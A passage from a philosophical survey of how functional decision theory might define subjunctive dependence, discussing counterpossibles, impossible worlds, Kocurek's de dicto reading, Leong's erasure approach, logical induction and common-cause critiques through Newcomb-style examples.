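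4. So if FDT returned "two-box", the second box would be empty. It would also contain a million, and it would contain a round square.

Schwarz concludes that if this is how supposition works, "FDT is doomed". Williamson considers such proofs strong evidence for the standard view. Lewis's version of the proof requires both the conditional that if *p* were the largest prime, *p*! + 1 would be prime, and the conditional that if *p* were the largest prime, *p*! + 1 would be composite. A theory that avoids contradictions by rejecting one of these conditionals cannot use the proof.

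Opponents of the standard view reply that mathematicians writing a proof hold the rest of mathematics fixed, whereas people in other contexts need not. Mathematicians also stop when they reach a contradiction rather than going on to infer what is in a box. Kocurek finds both sides' accounts reasonable but incomplete. Opponents need independent evidence that context changes what people hold fixed, and defenders need to explain how trivially true conditionals can be useful steps in a proof. An FDT agent can escape Schwarz's argument by appealing to context, but she must specify which mathematics she holds fixed when she deliberates. If she holds all of it fixed, she can derive the contradiction.

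### Impossible worlds

Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, proposed treating impossible suppositions much as Lewis treated possible ones. On this account, a counterfactual is true if its "then" part holds in the closest worlds where its "if" part holds, but those worlds may be impossible. For example, in the closest world where Hobbes secretly squares the circle, the sick children never hear of it. Most metaphysicians think of worlds as abstract objects such as sets of sentences, so an impossible world can be an inconsistent set.

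Ordinary mathematical reasoning can't always apply inside these worlds. Williamson imagines someone who answers "11" when a quiz asks for 5 + 7. "If 5 + 7 were 13, I would have given the right answer" sounds false. But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more steps 0 would be 1, so someone with 0 right answers would have 1. Nolan's followers can reply that if 5 + 7 were 13, the laws of arithmetic would be different, so we cannot keep subtracting 1 from both sides. This blocks the derivation, but only a ranking of the worlds can determine which step fails.

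Few philosophers have offered a detailed ranking of impossible worlds by their closeness to ours. *How Close Are Impossible Worlds?* examines one, by Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, and proves that it has a counterintuitive result. One natural constraint is that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible world. Nolan rejects this constraint, and the following example shows why one might. A student writes a program that searches for a contradiction in PA and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. It sounds false that if the program printed "Contradiction!", PA would be consistent. But the constraint makes this conditional true, because there are possible worlds where the computer malfunctions and the program prints "Contradiction!", and PA is consistent in all of them. We seem to hold fixed that the program works, and so we imagine an impossible world.

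This way of judging closeness causes trouble in the Troll Bridge problem. If we hold fixed that the agent's program works, then in the closest world where the agent crosses, PA is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. So a ranking that gives the natural verdict about the student's program also leads the agent to believe that the troll would blow up the bridge if the agent crossed, which is the belief that seemed mistaken.

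### What the ranking has to deliver

Consider an FDT agent whose function returns "one-box". A ranking gives FDT's verdicts only if the closest worlds where it returns "two-box" meet four conditions:

- Some statements are false in them.
- The agent still has the same function, and her act follows its output.
- The forecast changes with the output as often as the predictor's accuracy implies.
- Everything that FDT treats as independent of the output stays the same.

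The second condition violates the constraint that Nolan rejects. In some possible worlds the agent's decision procedure returns "two-box" because she has a different procedure, but the ranking must place an impossible world where her actual procedure returns "two-box" closer than these.

The third condition is hard to justify by similarity alone. The table compares two candidate worlds with the actual one, assuming a perfect predictor.

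| | Actual world | Forecast stays the same | Forecast changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function returns | one-box | two-box | two-box |
| Agent takes | one box | both boxes | both boxes |
| Forecast | one-box | one-box | two-box |
| Opaque box | full | full | empty |

The world with the unchanged forecast differs from the actual world in two rows, and the world with the changed forecast differs in all four. If the closest world is the one that shares the most particular facts with ours, the forecast stays the same and two-boxing is better by $1,000. FDT's verdict follows only if preserving the predictor's accuracy matters more to closeness than preserving particular facts.

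But a ranking that favored preserving reliable patterns in general would also make the lesion depend on the decision to smoke. Smoking is a reliable sign of the lesion, so a smoker who supposed that her function returned "refrain" would have to suppose that she did not have the lesion. To avoid this, the ranking must preserve the match between function and forecast but not the match between smoking and lesion. It then presupposes the difference between the two cases that a definition of subjunctive dependence was supposed to explain.

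Ordinary language doesn't supply an independent justification. Schwarz imagines that the second box is empty and asks what would happen if the agent took only that box. The natural answer in English is that she would get an empty box. He allows another reading, on which she would get a million if the predictor is reliable enough. But he denies that the long-run success of one-boxers could show which English conditionals are true.

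An agent's success with a particular ranking might still justify using it. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might learn which rankings or graphs earn the most in a range of typical problems. This standard doesn't rely on intuitions about individual cases. But if training changes an agent before a predictor examines it, a causal theorist can explain the results without impossible worlds.

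### Why one false supposition brings another with it

Some conditionals about impossible arithmetic seem to hold in only one direction. If 2 divided 17, then 17 would not be prime, but if 17 were not prime, it might be divisible by 3 or 5 rather than 2. We would not expect either supposition to change the value of 2 + 2.

One blogger explains such cases with a graph of mathematical facts, where an arrow from one fact to another means that the second is true because of the first. No fact explains itself, and no two facts explain each other. To suppose that a fact is false is to suppose that everything downstream of it is false too, and to leave the rest unchanged. For example, 17 is prime because no number between 1 and 17 divides it, so the fact that 17 is prime is downstream of the fact that 2 does not divide it.

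As stated, the rule changes too much. The number 15 is not prime because 3 divides it, and also because 5 does. If we suppose that 3 does not divide 15, the rule makes 15 prime, even though 5 still divides it. The blogger leaves such cases for later work.

Logical strength explains the example of 17 more simply. By the definition of "prime", "2 divides 17" implies that 17 is not prime, but to infer "2 divides 17" from "17 is not prime", one would have to rule out every other possible divisor. The example of the calculators involves a different kind of asymmetry. If the Paris calculator works, "the sum is 7000" and "the display shows 7000" imply each other, but the display depends on the sum and not the reverse.

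Definitions can sometimes provide that direction. Someone could discover that 17 is prime by checking that it divides 1 × 2 × … × 16 + 1, and then conclude that 2 does not divide it. The primality of 17 would still depend on the facts about its divisors, because primality is defined in terms of divisors. Similarly, if a prediction program calls the agent's function as a subroutine, the program's definition refers to that function, which is a reason to draw an arrow from the function to the forecast. But two twins' programs do not refer to each other, so their definitions give no direction between them.

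### Kocurek's account

Kocurek, who is himself a causal decision theorist, argues that FDT rarely needs counterpossibles and can cope with them when it does. His first point concerns the phrase "the agent's decision algorithm". Philosophers would distinguish two readings:

- On the *de re* reading, it refers to the particular function she actually has, so supposing a different output is impossible.
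- On the *de dicto* reading, it refers to whatever function she has in the world we are considering. There are possible worlds where it returns "two-box" because she has a different function.

Kocurek argues that the *de dicto* reading still recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, smoking in the lesion case and staying in Damascus. Schwarz had similarly suggested that the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses *A*". If she were a different kind of agent, the predictor would probably have noticed.

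The two readings agree if the agent satisfies a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. Let *d* be the function she actually has, and let *D* be whatever function she has in a given world. The condition is that

P(*D* = *d*, supposing *D* returns *a*) = P(*D* = *d*, supposing *d* returns *a*) = 1.

The condition is that the agent is certain she would have the same function even if its output were different. Most people do not even know which function they have. Kocurek allows for exceptions, such as someone who has learned her algorithm through years of therapy, or a theorist so committed to one theory that she would follow it whatever it recommended. The condition is more plausible for artificial agents that can read their own source code, and FDT was originally designed for such agents.

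The two readings give different advice in Schwarz's Procreation case. A man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the son might well not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. FDT therefore recommends having children. On the *de dicto* reading, he supposes only that his own algorithm, whatever it is, returned "no children". His father's algorithm need not change under that supposition, so he can remain childless. Schwarz thinks FDT's advice is strange, so the case favours the *de dicto* reading.

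For agents who do need counterpossibles, Kocurek proposes letting the meanings of words vary. In 2006 astronomers redefined "planet" so that it excluded Pluto. "If Pluto were a planet, dozens of other objects would be planets too" is true if we imagine a different definition, and false if we keep the definition and imagine a larger Pluto. On Kocurek's account, we evaluate a counterpossible by finding pairs of an interpretation and a world that make the "if" part true, then checking whether the "then" part is true for those pairs.

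This helps with another of Schwarz's objections. An agent who supposes that FDT returned something else presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic. But the axioms imply that it did not, so she is certain of the axioms but not of everything they imply, which breaks the laws of probability. Kocurek replies that those laws apply to logical words as the theorist uses them. An agent might give probability 1 to a sentence she writes as "*A* and not-*A*", because her supposition has changed what she means by "not". The theorist, using "not" in its usual sense, still gives probability 0 to a real contradiction. This makes the agent's probabilities coherent, but they would be coherent whether or not she supposed that the forecast changed.

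A supposition can be reinterpreted in many ways. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists five ways to read "6288 + 1048 is not 7336".

| Reading | Result |
|---|---|
| All the symbols keep their meanings | Subtracting from both sides gives "0 is not 0", so no number equals itself |
| "+" changes only for this pair of numbers | 1 + 6288 + 1047 is still 7336, so the order and grouping of the numbers matter |
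| "+" means another operation, such as subtraction | The answer is 5240 |
| "1048" names another number, such as 712 | The answer is 7000 |
| The right-hand side is in base 16 | The correct answer is 1CA8 |

Changing the meaning of "+" does not by itself change what a calculator displays, just as redefining "planet" did not move Pluto. To suppose that both calculators display something different, we must pair the new meaning with a different world. An FDT agent could pair a new meaning of "my function" with a world where the forecast changes or with one where it stays the same. Kocurek says that only some pairs are reasonable and that context determines which, so he admits that the problem of counterpossibles in a sense remains. His account shows that an agent can reason coherently about impossible outputs, but it does not determine what depends on them.

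### Asking about a different function

Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant of FDT in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different function. She uses her actual function, *d*, to go through a list of other functions, work out how well she would do with each, and imitate the best one. The list does not include *d*.

An agent could have a different function, but the predictor forecasts the output of *d*. If the agent imagines using another function *f* while the forecast of *d* stays the same, two-boxing looks better. She must instead imagine that everyone who predicts *d* makes predictions as if *d* behaved like *f*. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that she still has to know what would happen if *d* returned an output that it does not in fact return.

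Their objection works if the agent imagines changing functions after the forecast. If she imagines having had *f* all along, the predictor would have examined *f*, and she doesn't have to suppose anything impossible. Kocurek's *de dicto* reading uses this. But the objection does hold for a twin who developed *d* independently on the other side of the universe. That twin would still have had *d* if the agent had always had a different function, so to imagine both of them choosing differently for a single reason, the agent has to suppose that *d* itself returned something else.

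### Erasing information about the choice

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), Chris Leong points out that an agent who knows everything about herself and her surroundings cannot consistently suppose that she will do anything other than what she will actually do. Leong proposes erasing information about her choice until more than one scenario is consistent, then choosing the act in the best scenario.

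From an outside observer's point of view, Newcomb's original problem requires no erasure, because both acts are consistent with the story. But if both boxes are transparent and the predictor is perfect, an agent who sees the million is certain to one-box, so two-boxing is inconsistent with the story. Erasing what she sees along with her choice leaves two scenarios. She either sees a million and takes it, or sees an empty box and gets $1,000, so one-boxing is better.

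The predictor still has to consider how a two-boxer would respond to seeing the million, which no two-boxer ever sees. Leong suggests that the predictor simulate the agent's response to an input representing this inconsistent situation, so that the impossibility is in the input instead of the output.

The advice can also depend on how much we erase. Suppose an agent who one-boxes will later choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while one who two-boxes will choose between nothing and $10 million. If we erase everything about how she decides, neither act has a definite value, because agents might differ in their later choices. Leong therefore compares complete policies. The best policy that starts with one-boxing earns $1,002,000, and the best that starts with two-boxing earns $10,001,000.

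Erasure avoids the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, since an agent who has forgotten that she maximises value can't prove that she will refuse the $10. It does less well with the smoking lesion. If we erase only the agent's choice, most of the remaining scenarios in which she smokes include the lesion, and most of those in which she refrains do not, so comparing them gives the same answer as EDT. Leong first considers limiting the method to problems where the reward depends only on what the agent does or what others predict she will do, but that excludes the smoking lesion problem.

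FDT supposes that the agent's own function returned an act other than the one it actually returns, which Leong considers inconsistent. To avoid this, Leong would replace the function, in every process that subjunctively depends on it, with a similar function that does return the other act. But Leong does not specify how similar the two functions must be, and we would need to know which processes depend on the original function before we could replace it.

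Leong thinks these counterfactuals describe someone's knowledge more than the world. Suppose a predictor knows that two people will each choose *A* after hearing either "the other person will choose *A*" or "the other person will choose the same as you". Someone who hears the first statement can treat the other person's choice as fixed, while someone who hears the second can treat it as varying with her own. If the predictor gives each person a different one of these statements, only the person who hears the second will think the choices are linked. On this view, two people can disagree about dependence without either being mistaken about the facts.

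### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

Soares defends reasoning from impossible suppositions. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, records his exchange with an anonymous correspondent. He argues that in a deterministic world, every act the agent does not perform contradicts a complete description of that world, so any agent that compares its options must reason about impossibilities. In his view, a good decision procedure works by making the bad options the contradictory ones.

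In his example, an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would normally do, and she would then have to spend $1,000 at a hospital. She also supposedly knows that she will take the $100 if and only if the ray strikes. An EDT agent expects to lose $900 by taking the $100, so she takes the $1, and the story is consistent. A CDT or FDT agent takes the $100, so the story is false of her.

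Soares applies this to the termite letter, where the output of the agent's function determines which combinations of letter and termites are consistent. He compares the two outputs, giving termites the same probability under each, and concludes that the agent should refuse.

Consistency alone does not justify keeping that probability the same. Two cases are consistent with the letter, paying without termites and refusing with them. An EDT agent who has the letter compares these cases and pays. Soares rejects the comparison because paying has no effect on termites, but that reason is already a judgment about dependence. He accepts that the question is which impossibilities to imagine, and that nobody has a general answer yet.

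Schwarz argues that not every decision theory requires agents to imagine impossibilities. He says a CDT agent who asks what would happen if she one-boxed can suppose that her function returned "one-box". What she supposes is possible if "her function" means whatever function she would have had in that case.

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* suggests using the contradictions as a test. If FDT returns "one-box", supposing that it returns "two-box" lets us prove everything, including 0 = 1, while supposing that it returns "one-box" does not. Ruling out every supposition that proves everything would leave FDT's actual recommendation. The paper presents the proposal as speculative. The test can identify what a function returns but not whether that is a good choice, since a program that always two-boxes would pass with "two-box".

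### Is there any fact about what else would change?

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay from 2026, argues that the facts these proposals try to capture usually don't exist. The predictor in Newcomb's problem probably does not run exactly the agent's algorithm. If the agent's algorithm returns "one-box", then according to the essay there is no fact about whether the predictor's different algorithm would have returned "two-box" in the impossible world where the agent's did, because no fact determines how one necessary truth would change if another were different. FDT would then give no advice unless the predictor ran an exact simulation.

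The essay also argues that correlation cannot define subjunctive dependence. An agent could ask what she would expect other algorithms to return if she learned that hers returned a certain act. But suppose an algorithm checks people for a lesion and, if it finds one, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. Her output would then be evidence about that algorithm's output, and she would refrain from smoking even though her choice had no influence on the check. FDT therefore needs a measure of similarity between algorithms that doesn't reduce to correlation between their decisions and that ignores irrelevant similarities, such as two people making similar jokes. The essay expresses doubt that any such measure exists.

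Another of its arguments is less convincing. In it, a man is psychologically identical to the agent until they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which he defects. If she defects too, they seem to have the same algorithm, so she should have cooperated. But if she cooperates, they seem to have different algorithms, so she should have defected. The argument assumes that her choice determines whether the algorithms are the same. She can hold his defection fixed if their functions differ, but not if they have the same function and input, because then supposing that she cooperates means supposing that he does too.

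A commenter gave the best reply to the main objection by showing how two different programs can be linked without assuming what either returns. In the example, the agent is in a red room and her twin is in a blue one. His program is written in a language that is the same as hers except that capital and lower-case letters swap meanings.

1. Suppose that her program cooperates in the red room, and consider the full record of its calculation.
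2. Swap "red" and "blue" throughout. The result is still a valid record of the same program, so it cooperates in the blue room.
3. Translating the program into the twin's language does not change what it does, so the twin cooperates.

The same argument works for defection. It requires that the program treat the colours alike, but it does not depend on which act the program returns. So a fact links their outputs even though their inputs and programs differ, and the link does not rest on a statistical correlation.

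This answers the claim that FDT can give advice only when the programs are exactly the same. It does not cover a brother who reasons somewhat like the agent, or a predictor who uses a rough model of her. No exact translation turns a record of her reasoning into a record of theirs, so the argument fails at step 2, and the essay's question about what they would have done is still unanswered.

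## Dependence for a reasoner who does not know the logical facts

An agent who is still deliberating doesn't know what her function returns. For her, "one-box" and "two-box" are both open possibilities, although it is mathematically false that the function returns one of them. We could therefore define dependence relative to her ignorance: *B* depends on *A*, for a given reasoner, if learning *A* would change the probability she gives to *B*. In symbols,

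P(*B* | *A*) ≠ P(*B*).

This definition doesn't need impossible worlds, and it allows degrees of dependence, since the probability can change by a little or a lot. It might cover the brother who reasons somewhat like the agent. But it requires probabilities for mathematical claims that nobody has proved or refuted, and ordinary probability theory doesn't provide them.

### A market in mathematical claims

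*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two ways of being unsure what a computer will output. Someone who knows the program may not know the input, perhaps because it came from a coin toss she didn't see. Or she may know the input but not have worked out the answer, for example if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. She needs an observation to learn how the coin landed, but she can work out the digit just by thinking.

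Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the digit. If one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the digit is 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is 7, so anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain that the digit is 7.

Garrabrant and colleagues replace this requirement with a stock market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and its price each day is the reasoner's probability for the sentence that day. A theorem prover publishes more theorems each day. A trader exploits the market if her possible gains grow without limit while her possible losses stay bounded. For example, if "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, a trader can buy a share every day and gain 50 cents on each once the prover publishes the sentence. A sequence of prices is a "logical inductor"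 if no trader can exploit it with a strategy that a computer can work out reasonably quickly. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces such prices, though it is far too slow to use.

The market values a trader's shares without waiting for proofs of the sentences she bet on. It considers what the shares would be worth in every "world" that remains open, where a world is any assignment of true and false to sentences that fits the published theorems and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Suppose the prover publishes "φ or ψ" but never proves either one. A trader who bought ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents has paid $5, and her shares are worth at least $10 in every open world. According to *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), using worlds gives even unprovable sentences a probability, whereas a market that paid only on proof would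 measure whether sentences are provable.

The price of every theorem approaches 1 and the price of every refutable sentence approaches 0, but the earlier prices matter more for a definition of dependence. Suppose each day brings seven new claims, always with exactly three true, and it is hard to tell which three. The seven prices will come to add up to about 3 long before the prover settles any of the claims. Similarly, the prices can reflect that two programs always agree while leaving uncertain what either returns. If a partner matches the agent in 80% of cases and no quick method identifies the exceptions, the price of "they match today" will approach 0.8.

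These results hold only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could set every price to zero on day 23 and the sequence would still be a logical inductor. A definition of dependence that used the prices on one day could therefore be badly wrong.

### When the fact is settled

Garrabrant and colleagues define the probability of φ given ψ in the usual way, as the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. They cap this ratio at 1 because early prices can be inconsistent. For example, if "φ and ψ" cost 12 cents and ψ cost 1 cent, the ratio would be 1,200%. If the price of ψ is zero, they set the probability of everything given ψ to 1.

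The calculator example shows what happens as a reasoner becomes more certain. Suppose she is unsure about a carry, so she has narrowed 6288 + 1048 down to 7336 or 7346. Each calculator has an independent 1% chance of showing the wrong one of these two numbers. She then learns the answer, either from the Paris display or by being told the sum. The table shows how much more probable she finds it that the Tokyo calculator shows 7336 if the answer she learns is 7336 than if it is 7346.

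| Her probability that the sum is 7336 | Difference made by the Paris display | Difference made by the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0 | undefined |

When she has no idea which number is right, she can infer almost everything about the Tokyo display from the Paris one. If she is 99% sure the sum is 7336 and sees 7346 in Paris, it is as likely that the Paris calculator is faulty as that she was wrong about the sum. Once she has done the addition, she can infer nothing about Tokyo from a strange number in Paris. The link between the sum and the Tokyo display, however, stays equally strong until she is certain of the sum, when the probability of a Tokyo display conditional on any other sum becomes zero divided by zero.

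The convention for a price of zero fills this gap by giving everything probability 1 given that the sum is 7346, which matches the standard view of counterpossibles. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this unsatisfactory. In 1993, a mathematician would have said that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, non-modular elliptic curves would exist. After the theorem was proved in 1994, any conclusion followed logically from its being false. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that prices from before such a proof would match the mathematician's answer, but they have no guarantee of it.

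This is because their theorem about conditional prices guarantees that the prices given ψ form a logical inductor for the original theory with ψ added. If ψ is refutable, the enlarged theory is inconsistent, and eventually no open worlds are left in which to value traders' shares. No trader can then exploit the conditional prices, whatever they are, so the theorem does not constrain them.

*An approach to logical counterfactuals inspired by the Demski prior* also uses probabilities, but makes them part of the counterfactual world. If such a world were a list of true and false sentences, it would have sharp boundaries where, for example, φ and ψ are both true but "φ and ψ" is false. Giving each sentence a probability makes these boundaries less abrupt.

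### The evidential version of FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares describe in a footnote how FDT could do without a graph. The agent would choose the act *a* with the highest value of

E(V | FDT(P, *x*) = *a*),

where P is her probability distribution and *x* is what she has observed. She conditions on a fact about her function instead of on her physical act. If she gives both outputs some probability, she one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. This isn't just EDT under another name. As in FDT, she doesn't condition on what she observes, so she also refuses to pay in the XOR blackmail problem.

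Yudkowsky and Soares set this version aside because they lacked conditional probabilities given false logical sentences. Logical induction lets us calculate a conditional probability as a ratio whenever the condition has a probability above zero, but it gives no reason to trust the result. If an agent can foresee her choice, the output she is going to reject has a probability close to zero, and a tiny error in either probability in the ratio can change the result a lot.

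### Acts the agent never performs

Garrabrant shows that such errors can persist. He considers an agent that repeatedly faces the five-and-ten problem and uses a logical inductor to compare the expected value given each act. This agent might not learn to take the $10.

The reason lies in how traders bet on conditional probabilities. Let *p* be the market's probability for φ given ψ. A trader who thinks this is too low can buy one share of "φ and ψ" and sell *p* shares of ψ, which costs her nothing overall. The result depends on what turns out to be true:

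- If φ and ψ are both true, she gains 1 − *p*.
- If ψ is true and φ is false, she loses *p*.
- If ψ is false, she gains and loses nothing.

Now let ψ be "the agent takes the $10" and φ be "the agent gets nothing". A trader can keep betting on φ given ψ until the agent expects very little from taking the $10. The agent then takes the $5, so ψ is false and the trader loses nothing.

Prices that are nearly correct can still imply a harmful conditional probability. Suppose "the agent takes the $10" costs 0.1 cents and "the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing" costs 0.09 cents. Both sentences are false, so each price is within a tenth of a cent of the right value. But the ratio of the prices gives a 90% probability that the agent gets nothing if it takes the $10, so the agent assigns taking the $10 an expected value of $1.

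The agent could occasionally act at random, so that some of these bets are settled. This corrects the false belief about the $10, but it also changes what the conditional probabilities measure, removing the link between choice and forecast that FDT relies on. According to one analysis of agents that use logical inductors, even an evidential agent that explores in this way takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor can't foresee a random choice, the contents of the box don't vary with it, so the agent learns from its random acts that the choice makes no difference to the contents.

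### Dependence as failure of independence

A defender of FDT, discussing MacAskill's calculators, proposed that dependence is just a lack of independence across possible worlds. This fails for a fixed sum, because the answer is the same in every possible world and a constant can't correlate with anything. The worlds used in logical induction remove that difficulty, because a reasoner who hasn't done the sum has not yet ruled out worlds with different answers.

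The same defender suggested that a weak dependence might have a direction of sorts if each value of one variable goes with a single value of the other but not the reverse. For example, the sum of two numbers determines whether the sum is even, but its being even doesn't determine the sum. Failure of independence, however, is always mutual, so the scribe's page is evidence about the display even though the display doesn't depend on the page.

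The smoking lesion is a more serious problem for the proposal. Its probabilities match those of Newcomb's problem, so a definition that used only these probabilities would treat the two alike. Including the agent's craving as a variable can help, as in Eells's reply, but the definition would then depend on which variables the agent includes.

### The guess and the coin

A simple example shows that probabilities don't determine what to hold fixed. You guess how a fair coin has landed before you see it. You are equally likely to guess heads or tails, so there are four equally likely cases:

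| Guess | Coin | Guess and coin |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | same |
| heads | tails | different |
| tails | heads | different |
| tails | tails | same |

Suppose you guess heads and the coin has landed heads. What would have happened if you had guessed tails? If we hold the coin fixed, we move to the third row, where the coin shows heads and you are wrong. If we hold fixed whether the guess and the coin differ, we move to the fourth row, where the coin shows tails and you are right.

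The second answer is absurd, but the probabilities don't rule it out. Your guess is independent of the coin and also of whether the two differ, so we can't choose between the answers by holding fixed whatever is independent of the guess. Conditional probability doesn't help either, since the probability of tails given that you guessed tails is one half. We reject the second answer because we know that a guess can't turn over a coin that has already landed.

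If the guess is about whether a distant digit of π is odd or even, instead of about the coin, we are just as sure that a different guess would not change the digit. But we have no accepted counterpart to the causal model we used for the coin. A logical inductor provides only the joint probabilities of the guess and the digit's parity.

One reader suggested holding fixed the simpler of the two variables, which seems to be the coin. But we could take the guess and the comparison as basic and define the coin in terms of them, which would make the comparison simpler. The suggestion also gives FDT the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem. The forecast is presumably simpler than whether it matches the choice, so the rule would hold the forecast fixed, but an FDT agent holds the predictor's accuracy fixed and lets the forecast change.

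### Supposing only what one has not ruled out

One blogger argues that an agent may suppose a mathematical claim if and only if she doesn't explicitly know it to be false. Explicitly knowing this means that she can see the claim is false with almost no effort. The agent represents what she knows about arithmetic as a graph of sentences and inferences, and she changes this graph rather than arithmetic itself.

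The blogger wants a supposition to have only local effects and not to imply everything. Supposing that 2 + 2 = 5 implies everything, because the agent knows that it is false, and it affects other sums, because she can rewrite them in terms of 2 + 2. But someone who has never tried to factorise 3871 can suppose that it is prime. The blogger says that she can then infer that 11613, which is 3 × 3871, is not prime.

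This example is not quite right, since 11613 is divisible by 3 whether or not 3871 is prime, so the conclusion follows from the supposition but does not depend on it. The number of divisors of 11613 would be a better example. If 3871 is prime, there are exactly four, and otherwise there are more. In fact 3871 is 7 × 7 × 79, and 11613 has twelve divisors. Once the agent discovers this, she removes the supposition from her graph along with everything that rests only on it.

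The criterion determines which claims she may suppose, but not what else changes with them. She still has to guess how unproved claims are connected. What she can suppose also depends on how hard she has thought. Before doing any arithmetic, she can suppose that 6288 + 1048 is 7000. Once she notices that 8 + 8 ends in 6, she can't suppose that, but she can still suppose 7346 until she checks the carry. After that, she can no longer suppose any wrong answer, so for her the displays no longer depend on the sum.

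This may be acceptable during deliberation. The agent can consider different outputs of her function while she is still computing it. Once she has decided, she no longer needs the alternatives. But she may foresee that she will one-box while she is still working out what two-boxing would bring, and the criterion then prevents her from finishing the comparison. If she two-boxes and finds the opaque box empty, she can't say that it would have been full had her function returned "one-box". And an observer who has already proved what her function returns would have to deny a dependence that she relies on, though both of them know how the predictor works. If dependence is supposed to explain why one-boxers find the box full, it shouldn't disappear when somebody finishes a calculation.

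### Using someone else's ignorance

Ordinary counterfactuals raise a similar problem. Hájek (2014) discusses two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. We readily accept "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" because we know that somebody shot him. But our present beliefs don't support "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have." The philosopher Dorothy Edgington holds that the second sentence also expresses a conditional probability, but usually not the speaker's current one.

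*Probabilities of Counterfactuals* (Bradley 2021) identifies the probability of a counterfactual with the conditional probability we would expect from an expert who reasons faultlessly and knows as much about the world as anyone could at the time. Before the shooting, such an expert might still have been unsure whether anyone would shoot Kennedy, but would never have been unsure what 6288 + 1048 is. The expert therefore can't tell an FDT agent what would follow from an output that the agent's function doesn't return.

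To preserve dependence on settled logical facts, we would have to go back to an earlier stage of reasoning instead of an earlier time. For example, we could use a logical inductor's probabilities from before the prover refuted the claim. Mathematicians could then still say what would have followed if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, judging by what they knew in 1993. But the stage must be late enough for the probabilities to be reliable and early enough that the claim is not yet settled. A related difficulty, which Garrabrant names as the other main obstacle to a decision theory based on logical inductors, is that the agent has no way to choose as if it had not yet learned the results of its computations.

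### Functional dependence in logic

Logicians study a stricter relation that doesn't involve probabilities. In *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, van Benthem (2025) explains that a variable *y* depends on a set of variables *X* if any two possible states that agree on *X* also agree on *y*, so fixing *X* determines the value of *y*. Independence is the opposite extreme, where fixing *X* places no restriction on *y*, and correlation lies in between. The same relation holds between questions when an answer to one automatically gives an answer to another, so it is also a relation between things one can learn.

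Dependence arises because some combinations of values never occur. The guess, the coin and the comparison have two values each, which makes eight combinations, but only four can occur, so any two of the variables determine the third. We therefore can't use functional dependence to decide what to hold fixed in the coin example either.

Settled facts cause trouble here too. If the sum is 7336 in every state, any two states agree on it, so it depends on everything, including the colour of the Paris calculator. In probability, by contrast, a constant is independent of everything. Neither relation distinguishes the facts that matter to a settled sum from those that don't.

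Van Benthem also distinguishes a function that happens to exist in one collection of states from a rule that works in every situation a theory allows. A theorem by the logician Evert Beth gives conditions under which a dependence that holds throughout a theory can be written as an explicit formula in the theory's own language. Requiring such a rule would exclude the pink calculators, because no general theory of calculators implies that their colours must match, even if they match in every state we have listed. The displays do follow a rule, if we assume arithmetic and that both machines work. But if a lesion always caused both smoking and cancer, and nothing else caused either, a theory that included these facts would also provide a rule for inferring cancer from smoking.

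## Whether causation or a common cause already covers the cases

### The source code as a common cause

Casper thinks there is no special relation to define. An agent's source code causes her act, and it also causes the forecast of anyone who has studied her. The act and the forecast therefore match for the same reason two copies of a newspaper do. He dislikes the term "subjunctive dependence" because he thinks it gives an impressive name to an ordinary common cause.

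Smoking and cancer also have a common cause, the lesion, so the common-cause reading needs another way to distinguish the lesion from the predictor. Physical causes are enough to distinguish them, because a change in how the agent decides would change the forecast but would not remove the lesion.

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the link between two calculators may seem at first to come from a common cause, since any two calculators on Earth probably owe their existence to many of the same historical events. As a counterexample to the common-cause reading, they give two calculators on different sides of the universe, whose makers discovered arithmetic independently.

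Citing the early universe as a common cause of humans and aliens does not explain why the displays agree, because it would have been just as much a common cause if the aliens had built a machine that subtracts. A more convincing reply is that nothing is left to explain once we know that human engineers wired one machine to add and alien engineers wired another to add, since any two working adders agree. The displays are correlated only for someone who has not done the sum, since the sum is enough to predict both.

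Anyone who accepts this common-cause reading has to give up cooperation between agents that share a decision function but no history. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an alien who happens to have developed the same decision function. If a designer rewrote the agent's program, nothing about the alien would change. By Casper's definition the alien's choice is therefore independent of hers, and she should defect, whereas FDT recommends cooperating. Giving up cooperation in such cases may not matter much, since the predictors and copies that people actually discuss nearly always share some history with the agent.

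### From the lesion to the predictor by small steps

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that ordinary causal reasoning gives the right answer in every realistic case. He starts from the smoking lesion, where almost everyone accepts the causal verdict, and changes it in small steps towards Newcomb's problem. Anyone who would smoke in the first case but take one box in Newcomb's problem then has to say which change made the difference.

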